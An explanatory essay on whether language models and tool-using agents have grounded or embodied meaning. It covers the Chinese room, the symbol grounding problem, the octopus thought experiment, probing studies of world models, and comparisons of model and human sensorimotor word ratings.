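# Embodiment and grounding in language-model agents that use tools, files and devices

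## What do grounding and embodiment mean for a language model?

Grounding is the connection between a word, or any other symbol, and the thing it stands for. Embodiment is having a body with which to sense and act. Philosophers and cognitive scientists developed both ideas mainly to explain how people and animals come to think about the world. People now also use them in disputes about language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn most of their abilities from text. These disputes concern whether a model's words are about anything apart from what readers take them to be about, and whether the answer changes when developers connect the model to files, web services and machines.

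A language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and uses the vectors to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Training repeatedly compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Developers usually then train the model further to favour helpful, harmless and accurate answers.

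A chat-only model's only output is text for a person to read. If it writes "delete the old file", the file remains until someone deletes it. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, software outside the model carries it out, and the result returns to the model as new input.

### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

The best-known argument that such a program could never understand what it writes comes from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, Schank's program could answer no,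 although the story leaves this unstated.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and his replies answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he is doing everything the computer does, Searle concludes that understanding cannot consist of running the program.

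An obvious response is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. He accuses his opponents of begging the question when they insist that the system must understand. The same charge can be made against his answer, because it assumes that the man must understand whatever goes on inside him, which defenders of the system deny.

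The reply to Searle that bears most on agents is the robot reply. It holds that if the computer were put in a machine with a television camera, arms and legs, and the program steered the machine, its symbols would be about the things it sees and handles. Searle answers by imagining himself back in the room. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and some of those he passes out drive the motors, but he has no way of knowing this, and he is still matching shapes. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, a 2025 paper, sums up his point by saying that added sense organs supply "just more Chinese". An agent's tool results commonly reach the model as text, so Searle's answer applies to them almost word for word. He also noted that by asking for causal relations with the outside world, defenders of the robot reply concede that symbol manipulation alone is not enough.

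In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a system could have a meaning of their own, instead of one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The marks in a book have meaning only for its readers. The same seems true of the symbols in a computer that manipulates them by shape, however well it does so.

Harnad's illustration is a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would look up a string of characters, find other strings, look those up and find more, and never arrive at what any of them means. Harnad allows that this might just be possible, since people who decipher ancient scripts manage something close to it, but they rely on a first language and their experience of the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language, whose situation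 resembles that of a purely symbolic machine. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) applies graph theory to digital dictionaries and starts from the same requirement that nonverbal information from outside must ground at least some of the words. The rest can be learned from definitions once a few words have meaning.

Harnad thought that connecting the machine to a camera would not be enough, because the hard part is picking out the things that the symbols name from the camera's input. He proposed two kinds of inner representation to do this. Iconic representations are analogue copies of sensory input, such as the many shapes that horses cast on a retina, and they allow us to tell one horse from another. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. The word "horse" names the category, and further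 symbols combine names that are already grounded in this way. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the features. He therefore believed, unlike Searle, that a better design could solve the problem he had posed.

Today's language models are neural networks. Patterns of word use shape their vectors, so the vectors are less arbitrary than the symbols Harnad had in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the same difficulty still arises, and call it the vector grounding problem, because a model trained on text has numbers that stand for relations among words and more numbers computed from those.

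### Five relations that share a name

Much of the confusion over whether language models are "grounded" arises because researchers use the word for at least five different relations. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish these relations.

Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about. The word "Paris" is grounded in this way, and arguably a map of Paris is too. Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to the experience of perceiving or handling what it names. For example, it connects "football" to the look of a pitch, the sound of a kick and the movement of the leg. Relational grounding connects words to other words, as "bachelor" connects to "unmarried" and "male".

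Communicative grounding is the process by which two people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other. They ask, repeat and rephrase when necessary, until both can take what was said for granted. Epistemic grounding ties an answer to a store of information. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, searched rules and facts about blood infections before it suggested a diagnosis. When engineers today call a chatbot's answer grounded, they usually mean it in a similar sense, that the answer is based on a document or database someone could check.

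On their account, only referential grounding meets Harnad's challenge. Sensorimotor grounding links a word to an inner image, but one can still ask what makes it an image of a dog. One can ask the same about a database entry or a speaker's side of a conversation. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, the critic Cojocariu (2026) accepts this argument and agrees that referential grounding is the relation that matters, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

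Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to distinguish linking words to sensory experience from referring to things in the world. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people perceive and every movement they make, from birth onwards. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would richly link its words to sights, sounds and movements. It would still have learned from recordings of others' interactions with the world, much as a language model learns from people's writing. I think the case shows that the two relations are different, but it leaves open whether one helps to bring about the other.

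Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions for referential grounding from mainstream theories of mental representation. First, a state inside the system must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire, though the chain connecting them may be long and indirect. Second, the system must have a history of evolution, learning or training that preserved the state because it carried that information. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke has no such history, so it can't misrepresent fire, but a brain cell that evolved to detect edges misrepresents the scene if it fires when no edge is there.

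### Keeping track of how things stand

State tracking is separate from all five. It means keeping an accurate account of the environment's current state, including the effects of one's own actions. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT from 1968, moved virtual blocks in response to typed English commands and could work out where a block was after a move. Winograd had fixed by hand what "block" and "red" stood for, so on Harnad's view the program's words had no meaning of their own, but its record of the blocks could still be accurate. Conversely, someone who says that the car is in the garage, when a daughter has just driven off in it, is still referring to the car but is wrong about where it is.

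### What counts as a body

The weakest definition of embodiment requires only a loop of perception and action, in which a system acts on its surroundings, perceives the result, and acts again. An agent that edits files meets this definition, but so does a thermostat, which is a reason to doubt that the definition captures much of what people mean by the word.

A narrower definition requires a body with a location and limits of its own, though the body may be simulated. For example, a character in a virtual house has to cross the room before it can open the fridge. A still narrower definition requires a physical body, with sensors and motors that wear, slip and collide with things. The strictest definition requires a living body, which must keep itself alive and for which some outcomes are therefore good or bad. This requirement is common among enactivists, who hold that an organism comes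 to know its surroundings through its own activity in them.

Searle's view is close to this last position but not identical to it. He attributes human understanding to our being "a certain sort of organism" with a particular biological structure, but he leaves open that Martians made of different stuff might understand too. He holds that understanding requires the right causal powers, and that which materials have them is an empirical question.

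Psychologists also speak of weak and strong embodiment in another sense. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* defines the weak version as the claim that people reactivate some sensory and motor experience when they understand language, and the strong version as the claim that they could not understand it without doing so. Both claims are about human comprehension, so they do not settle which machines have bodies.

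Having a body does not settle the question of reference either. In a later blog post also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a language model attached to a robot to turn spoken requests into motor commands. They argue that the model gains no new power to refer merely because another part of the machine moves. They contrast it with newer robot models whose training links images, movements and success at a task, so that some inner states are retained because they help the robot act well.

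### "The file report.txt is empty"

Suppose a user tells a chat-only model that a script crashed and asks what happened to the script's output. The model replies, "The file report.txt is empty." An agent that is asked the same question sends a command to list the file's size, gets back the text "0 bytes", and writes the same sentence.

Relational grounding does not distinguish the two cases. In both, the model can connect "empty" with "zero bytes" and infer that a line count would be zero. Sensorimotor grounding does not distinguish them either if the agent works through text. A person who opens an empty file sees a blank window, but neither model receives any comparable input. An agent that works from screenshots would come closer to what the person sees.

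Communicative grounding depends on whether the user and the model mean the same thing. They may mean different files if two folders each contain a report.txt. They may also use "empty" differently, since an accountant might call a file empty when it holds only column headings, even though the operating system lists its size as more than zero bytes. A chat-only model can resolve these ambiguities by asking the user, but it can still be wrong about the file even when it understands the user perfectly.

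The agent has better epistemic grounding than the chat-only model because it can base its answer on a file listing, while the chat-only model has to guess from what crashed scripts tend to leave behind. If the user pastes the listing into the conversation, both answers rest on the same evidence. Even a listing can mislead if the command ran in the wrong folder.

Reference needs more care because the sentence contains both general words and a name. Whether a chat-only model's "file" and "empty" are about files and emptiness depends on what training on text can achieve. The name "report.txt" is supposed to pick out one file on one disk. If the user has mentioned that file, the model may borrow the reference, much as people talk about ancient cities they know only from books. If nobody has mentioned it and the model has just produced a likely filename, the name doesn't refer to any particular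 file.

The agent's sentence has a better causal link to the file, because the returned text would have been different if the file had contained anything. This largely meets the condition about information. The condition about history is harder to meet. Training on tasks where success depended on the real contents of files could meet it, but connecting a finished chat model to a command line would not, if the reasoning about the bolted-on robot is right. Searle would not be persuaded in either case, since the man in the room could send the command and receive "0 bytes" without knowing that files exist. One reply is that a program has much easier access to a file than to a hamburger, since an empty file is simply one that contains zero bytes, and a program can measure that directly.

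An agent that says "the file report.txt is empty" also has to track whether that stays true. If the agent or another program then writes a line to the file, the sentence becomes false, although its reference and its source haven't changed. An agent that repeats the sentence an hour later has failed at state tracking. A chat-only model can track only the changes that someone reports to it.

The agent has a loop of perception and action, which the chat-only model by itself lacks. Neither has a body in any of the narrower senses of embodiment, and nothing happens to either of them if the report is lost.

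Even if the agent's sentence is about the file, it is unclear what carries that content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it is the underlying model, the temporary state of the whole software system, or the loop as it runs over time. The same network, with the same parameters, could have produced the sentence in both conversations. If the network carries the content, connecting a tool cannot change what its word "file" means. If the loop carries it, the agent may refer to something that the model alone does not.

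## Can a model trained only on text know what its words refer to?

If the content of an agent's words is in the network, that content depends largely on what the network learned before it had access to tools. Most of that learning comes from text. Many current models also train on images and the results of actions, but philosophers argue mainly about text-only models, because any reference their words have must come through people's writing.

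### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

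The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A mentioned ropes and nails. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

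The argument behind the story runs as follows:

1. Meaning connects language to something outside language. Bender and Koller define it as a set of pairs (e, i), in which e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use e to convey. To understand an expression is to get from e to i.
2. A language model, as they define it, trains only on predicting strings of text. Its data contain expressions but no intentions.
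3. A learner that sees only one side of a relation cannot learn the relation.
4. So the model does not learn meaning, however much text it sees.

The intentions need not concern physical things. Among the worlds that people talk about, Bender and Koller include bank accounts and computer file systems.

They also predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive conversation test, because people keep finding new things to say about a changing world. When they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" The prediction has held up poorly. By 2023, models often produced plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults, as Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out. They retold the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. In that version, the octopus's behaviour no longer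 shows that anything is missing, and the conclusion depends entirely on the claim that text gives a learner only one side of the relation.

Bender and Koller's own example from programming shows why this claim is doubtful. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without running any of it, and then asking the model to execute a program and report the output. They consider this plainly unfair, since the code does not come with a record of what it does. But colleagues pointed out that some of the code on GitHub consists of unit tests, which state the output that a piece of code should produce from a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but replied that its developer would have to equip it to recognise and interpret them, and that it would then have partial grounding as well as form.

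It isn't clear why the developer would have to do this. Unit tests appear to a language model as ordinary text, and working out what the code does helps the model predict the output written in them. Other writing also pairs instructions with their results, such as a recipe followed by complaints that the cake collapsed. Text therefore contains more evidence about the world than the octopus story suggests, though this does not show that a model's words refer to anything.

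Bender and Koller's argument is also narrower than people often assume. They exempt systems trained on data that specify more than form, such as reading-comprehension questions with marked answers. Developers now train chat models further on judgments about which answers are good, so the argument in its strict form covers only the model before this stage.

### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) accept that text is full of information about the world but deny that a model's words refer to it. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, they argue that language models get round the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by exploiting text written by people who had already connected their words to things.

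Their analysis uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. Here the objects are sets and the arrows are relations, which may link one input to several outputs. A person in some situation h has a question and some background knowledge. The person can consult reliable human writing and interpret it, which yields a set of propositions, Human(h). Or the person can type a prompt, let the model produce an output, and interpret that, which yields another set, AI(h). The model's answer is sound when

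AI(h) ⊆ Human(h),

that is, when every proposition in the answer is one that the person could have drawn from the reliable writing.

If someone asks for the main inputs of photosynthesis, and the reliable sources give light, carbon dioxide and water, then the answer "light and carbon dioxide" is sound but incomplete. The answer "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is unsound, and Floridi and colleagues define unsound answers as hallucinations. A refusal to answer always counts as sound, because it yields the empty set, which is a subset of every set.

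The diagram also has an arrow from people directly to the world, which stands for experience. The model's route has no such arrow. Floridi and colleagues therefore argue that a model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", whereas a person can use the sentence to make a claim about Paris and can check it. They add that the reader interprets the model's output, so turning that output into a proposition is also a human act.

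The formalism clearly defines one kind of error, but it does not prove the conclusion about grounding. Floridi and colleagues leave the experience arrow off the model's route because they already hold that models have no experience of the world. Their test of soundness compares the model with human writing rather than with the world. They acknowledge that a hallucination in their sense may be true, and that a false statement passes if the reliable sources contain the same mistake.

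Floridi and colleagues' treatment of tools is harder to defend. They say that when an agent runs a search or executes code, the result is merely more content, and that repeating ungrounded steps does not produce grounding. Yet they define content as text that humans wrote. If an agent lists a file and gets back "0 bytes", the operating system, not a person, produced that answer by checking the file. They could reply that the listing is still only a representation, as they say of camera images and robot sensor data. But then the problem would be that the model lacks experience, regardless of whether a human had grounded the text beforehand.

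### How training could supply reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière think some language models already meet both of their conditions for referential grounding, one about information and one about history.

On the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people write about dogs, elections and rainstorms after dealing with them or hearing about them, so the patterns in text partly depend on those things. The causal chain from a rainstorm to a model's vector runs through people, as does the chain from an ancient city to most people's thoughts about it. In their later blog post, they grant that models differ from living things in depending entirely on such chains.

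Floridi and colleagues agree that the chain exists and call the resulting reference derivative. The main question is whether someone can borrow reference without having any of their own. A person who has never been to Paris can refer to it, but that person has seen other cities, while a text-only model has seen none. The model can borrow all of its reference under theories that require only the right causes and history, but not under theories that require some first-hand contact. Defenders of first-hand contact have to say how much is enough.

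For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Suppose people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia will get low marks from raters who know that the capital is Canberra. Internal states that carry the correct information help the model score well, so training preserves them. Whether an answer counts as a success depends on a fact about Australia, which gives the internal state the function of tracking that fact.

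The strength of this argument depends on what the raters reward. If they check the facts, training favours states that track the facts, but if they reward whatever sounds right to them, it favours states that track their opinions and so are about those opinions instead. Automatic checks avoid part of this problem. When training rewards code only if it runs and returns the right output, the reward doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the code.

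Other critics think the conditions are too easy to meet. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller so that they guide successful behaviour, and asks what the difference is. One could accept that such a controller represents something simple, such as a temperature, without crediting it with a mind. That reply invites the question, raised in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), of what referential grounding gains us if it is not evidence of understanding.

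Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not claiming that models understand language or "know" what they mean. They think grounded internal states may be a crucial step towards understanding but are probably not enough for it. So even if they are right, a text-only model's words may refer to things without the model knowing what they refer to.

### Thought without senses, and meaning as use

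In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argues that a being could think without ever having had the capacity to sense. Such a being, which he calls a pure thinker, might reason about mathematics, for example, or about its own existence. If pure thinkers are possible, a language model's lack of senses does not by itself show that it cannot think or understand.

This assumes that at least some concepts get their content without any help from perception, which is easier to believe of "seven" or "if" than of "coconut". Chalmers's conclusion is also limited, since it removes an objection to machine thought without showing that any existing model thinks. Trott argues similarly from psychology that a model's lack of senses counts strongly against it only if people need sensory simulation to understand language.

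Reto Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, rejects the problem. He argues that it arises only if we think of meaning as something that must be attached to inner symbols. He prefers a view that goes back to Wittgenstein, in which words have meaning because of how people use them under shared norms. A person who uses "bachelor" correctly accepts certain inferences and rejects others, and other people correct mistakes. Gubelmann holds that models take part in some of these practices because training on human feedback teaches them what counts as a correct or acceptable answer.

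Floridi and colleagues reply that following norms requires an agent who can give reasons, make commitments and be answerable for them. In training, a low score changes a model's parameters, but the model does not consider whether the score was deserved. They say people use models within normative practices, but the models do not take part in those practices. Bender and Koller had earlier made the related objection that "use" in the slogan "meaning is use" refers to conveying intentions to real people, not just to the distribution of words in a body of text.

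The 2024 case of *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Floridi and colleagues discuss for another purpose, shows how hard it is to separate meaning from responsibility. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. This fits the view that responsibility belongs to the people who deploy a model. But an airline may also be liable for what a human clerk tells a passenger, and that doesn't imply that the clerk's words had no meaning.

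### Colours, cities and game boards

These arguments leave open what a model trained on text learns about the world. To find out, researchers often use a probe, a small model trained to read some fact, such as a city's latitude, from a network's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds on cities it was not trained on, the vectors contain information about location. Most of the experiments below date from 2021 to 2023 and used models several generations behind today's.

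Colour was an early test case. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that language models' vectors for colour words correspond in structure to CIELAB, a colour space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. Patel and Pavlick (2022) prompted models with some colour names and their RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue, then asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, did well.

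Patel and Pavlick also built small grids out of text characters, in which the position of one special character illustrated a word such as "left" or "north". From a few examples, GPT-3 could describe new grids even when the experimenters rotated the whole grid world, but smaller models could not. A model that had only memorised the usual use of "left" would get the rotated grids wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière take these results to suggest that language models may learn representations that closely reflect the structure of space.

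Studies of geography have found similar results on a larger scale. Liétard and colleagues (2021) probed several models for the coordinates of places and for which countries share a border. Every model beat chance, and larger models did better. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed the Llama-2 family of models with the names of tens of thousands of places. In the largest model, a linear probe accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world. They found comparable information about when historical figures lived and when artists released their works.

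Gurnee and Tegmark also withheld whole regions from the probe's training data. The probe then tended to put the missing places in roughly the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. They took this as weak evidence that the model had learned something like a map, and that the probe had memorised how to convert the model's coordinates into ours.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the most informative experiments also change the internal states and observe the effect. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs trapped between their own. They trained a small network on about 20 million randomly generated legal games, each written as a list of moves, without showing it a board or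 giving it the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01 per cent of the time. When they removed from training all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the network still made almost no illegal predictions in those games, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

A probe could read whether each square was empty, black or white with an error rate of about 1.7 per cent. The researchers then altered the network's internal activations to correspond to a board with one disc changed. The network's predictions switched to the moves that are legal on the altered board, as would be expected if it used its information about the board. The predicted set of moves differed from the correct set by 0.12 moves on average, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activations alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could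 produce.

Later work supports part of this picture and complicates the rest. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a simple linear probe could read the board well when it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, but did much worse when it classified them as black or white. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested how networks learn a new task from the same kind of data. Networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. A network trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits well, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. Evidently, a network can predict accurately without a full model of whatever produced the data.

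Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism that links words to a described scene. According to Floridi and colleagues, Wu's team trained models on data that kept tokens describing the surroundings separate from tokens for speech. A matching scene made the corresponding word easier to predict than word co-occurrence alone could explain. Wu's team traced the effect to attention heads in the middle layers. These heads move information between positions in the text, and disabling some of them made prediction worse. Floridi and colleagues accept the finding but reply that the model has linked one set of representations to another, rather than to the world.

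### From a matching structure to reference

These experiments show that text can give a network usable information about colours, places and game boards. They refute the strong claim that a network learns only which words go together in sentences. Deciding whether the network's states are about these things requires a further argument, because the same structure can match many things.

Suppose someone finds an unlabelled sketch of five dots. The distances between the dots might match those between five towns in Peru, five stars, and five rivets on a bridge. The match alone does not make the sketch a map of the towns, but a mapmaker's intention or a traveller's use could. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about networks of words. They note that indefinitely many networks of representations could be internally coherent, and ask what makes one of them appropriate to our world. This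 is also a problem for theories on which meaning consists only in the relations among a system's concepts. In their experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark supplied the true coordinates that turned the model's vectors into positions on the globe.

Unlike the sketch, a language model has the causal link, since its vectors come from text that was about Peru. The Othello interventions add evidence of use, because the network chose different moves when researchers changed its internal states. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore suggest, tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough for reference in formal domains such as board games. Othello is an especially favourable case because the list of moves fully determines the board, so a network that gets the list right can hardly be wrong about the position.

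Cities are different because what people write about them can be false. If nearly every text puts a village on the wrong bank of a river, a network that learns the wrong bank will predict those texts better than one that learns the right bank. Training on prediction alone would preserve the internal state that matches the texts. It is then hard to say that the state's function is to track the village and that it is failing, because one could equally say that it correctly tracks what people write. This would change if the model were fine-tuned with its answers checked against the village's actual location, or if it were trained by acting on tasks where success depends on which bank the village is on.

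Even when a model's internal state refers to something, it may not divide the world into the same categories as our words. The Othello network distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's, which suits predicting moves better than distinguishing black from white, though a person watching the game would probably describe the board by colour. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that what a model's states represent is partly or wholly alien to us. If so, a model could write "coconut" in all the right places while the state that produces the word represents something that no human word quite names.

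## What do senses and a body add to understanding?

People learn what a coconut is partly by seeing one, feeling its weight and struggling to open it. A text-only model learns from what people write about coconuts. If writers leave out something that matters, a model with a camera or a body should match human understanding more closely than a text-only model.

### Reasons to expect a gain

In psychology, *Grounded Cognition* (Barsalou, 2008) proposes that thinking depends on simulations, in which the brain partly re-creates earlier perceptions and movements, and also on the state of the body and the situation in which a person acts. Thinking about a coconut would then reuse some of what the brain did when the person saw and held one. Barsalou rejected the traditional view that the mind computes with abstract symbols, independently of the brain's systems for perception and action. *Issues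 in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* also lists regularities of the environment, such as gravity always pulling things down, among the influences on thinking.

Trott reviews the human evidence for simulation. People who read "He hammered the nail into the wall" recognise a picture of a horizontal nail faster than people who read that he hammered it into the floor, although neither sentence mentions the nail's direction. In another experiment, magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that controls the arms led people to recognise arm words such as "pick" faster than leg words such as "kick", and pulses to the leg area had the opposite effect.

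The pulse experiment shows that the motor system influences how people process words. But people recognised both kinds of word, so it does not show that someone without a working motor system would fail to understand "kick". The evidence is also uneven. Trott notes that an attempt to detect simulated smells found none, and that not every experiment on simulated movement has replicated.

Another reason comes from robotics. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Many parts of each robot ran in parallel, each connected directly to the world through perception and action, with no central system to build a description of the room and plan from it. A robot built this way can look at a doorway again at any time, so it has less need to remember where the doorway is. Brooks still allowed "partial models of the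 world". A later history, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes this phrase from his reply to critics who accused him of ruling out inner models altogether. His argument was about behaviour, though, so it leaves open what a body would add to the understanding of words.

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, connected these ideas to language models. They set out five levels of experience, which they call World Scopes:

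1. a small, curated collection of text
2. text from across the internet
3. perception, such as images, sound and touch
4. embodiment, which they define as taking action in a real or simulated situation
5. social life, in which language has effects on other people

"Experience Grounds Language" illustrates its levels of experience with the question of whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A model trained on a small collection of text may learn only that all three can be held. Internet text may add that oranges and baseballs roll. Images may show that an orange is softer than a baseball, but they are a poor guide to how much force it takes to squash one. Someone who has handled all three knows that the orange and the baseball are similar in weight and texture, while the orange and the banana both have a peel and give way when squeezed.

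Bisk and colleagues argued for a research programme and did not test models at each level. They also thought that training on text was reaching diminishing returns. As an example of a lasting difficulty, they gave a sentence about parking in a compact space because it "looked (big/small) enough", where the model has to choose the right word. Training on text has since taken models much further than that, so researchers have to measure what perception still adds.

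### Ratings of 4,442 words

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains how to interpret such a measurement. If a text-only model and a grounded one represent the same concepts indistinguishably, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for those concepts. If the representations differ, human data can show which model is closer to the human mind.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on 4,442 English words, from concrete ones such as "flower" to abstract ones such as "justice". The human ratings came from two existing surveys. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features including how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine each thing is. Xu and colleagues used seven of these features, which they classed as non-sensorimotor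 because the questions do not ask about a particular sense or movement. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how far they experience each thing through six senses, including sensations from inside the body, and through actions of five body parts.

The researchers put the same questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two Google models, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text. When asked the Lancaster questions, the models kept replying that they had no body and could not experience anything by sensing or moving, so the researchers asked to what extent "human beings" experience each thing. The study therefore measures how well a model can predict what people report.

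For each feature, Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people at least as well as those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of features on which they found no credible evidence that the model did worse.

| Type of feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7 features) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensory (6 features) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
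| Motor (5 features) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Agreement clearly falls from the top row to the bottom, but only GPT-4 had any successes in the lower two rows. Its average ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm, where 1 would mean that the model and the people ranked the words identically. The correlation was only 0.64 for how exciting a word is, although that question isn't about a particular sense or movement.

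Xu and colleagues also compared features jointly. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta tastes and looks more like noodles. The researchers treated each word's ratings as a point in space and tested whether the distances between words were similar for models and people. Agreement on motor features was lower than on non-sensorimotor features in both model families, by 0.20 to 0.22 for the OpenAI models and by more than 0.2 for the Google models. Agreement on sensory features was also more than 0.2 lower for the Google models, but only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the OpenAI models. The results changed little when the researchers accounted for how concrete each word was.

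They suggest two explanations for the difficulty with movement. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, in which case better text could fix the problem. Or motor knowledge may depend more on having a body than sensory knowledge does, and if it requires one, no amount of text would be enough.

Later evidence suggests that text can supply at least some of what senses and a body add to understanding. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that Wu, Conde and colleagues substantially improved models' performance by fine-tuning them on some of the Lancaster ratings. Fine-tuning on ratings does not give a model senses or a body. Either the models already had much of the relevant information and needed to learn how to express it as a rating, or the ratings taught them enough to fill in the rest.

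Xu and colleagues' comparison with individual people is easier to pass than it sounds. One person's ratings are partly idiosyncratic, so a model that gives roughly the average answer can agree with each person better than two people agree with each other. GPT-4 did this for vision, touch and actions of the hand and arm, but that is not a good reason to conclude that it knows more about using hands than the people who rated the words.

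### What images change

To estimate the effect of vision, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM 2. They reasoned that if training on images helped, the newer model in each pair should improve most on features that people link closely to sight. In the human data, visual ratings correlated at 0.69 with how easy something is to imagine, but at only 0.01 with taste.

The pattern was as Xu and colleagues expected. The strength of a feature's link to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and about 26 per cent in Gemini's gains over PaLM 2. Ratings for touch also improved, although none of the models had a sense of touch. The researchers suggest that knowledge from one sense can spread to related ones, much as people can learn an object's shape by looking at it or feeling it.

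This is weak evidence that images caused the gains, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of images, since the companies disclose little about training. Gemini had also trained on images and video, yet it never matched the agreement between people on any sensory feature, including vision. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a more recent open model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which they take as support for their conclusion that models still struggle with sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek trained that model on text alone, so images may not be what set GPT-4 apart.

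A cleaner test is to train models that differ only in whether they receive images. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024) did this in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, using several model designs and datasets of different sizes. Images made word learning more efficient, but almost only when the models had little text, and richer text sometimes cancelled the benefit. Models that relied mainly on images also learned different things about words from models that relied mainly on text. This suggests that images and text provided partly different information, but the models did not combine the two well.

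Children learn from far less language than today's models do, so the result for small datasets may be more relevant to human learning. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match video frames with what people near the child were saying at the time. Given a word and four pictures, it then chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

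This shows that a fairly simple learner can connect some words to visible things using a small part of one child's experience, but not that the network understood the words as the child did. The network could not choose where to look, but it benefited from the child's behaviour, because the child turned towards things and picked them up, and the camera recorded the results.

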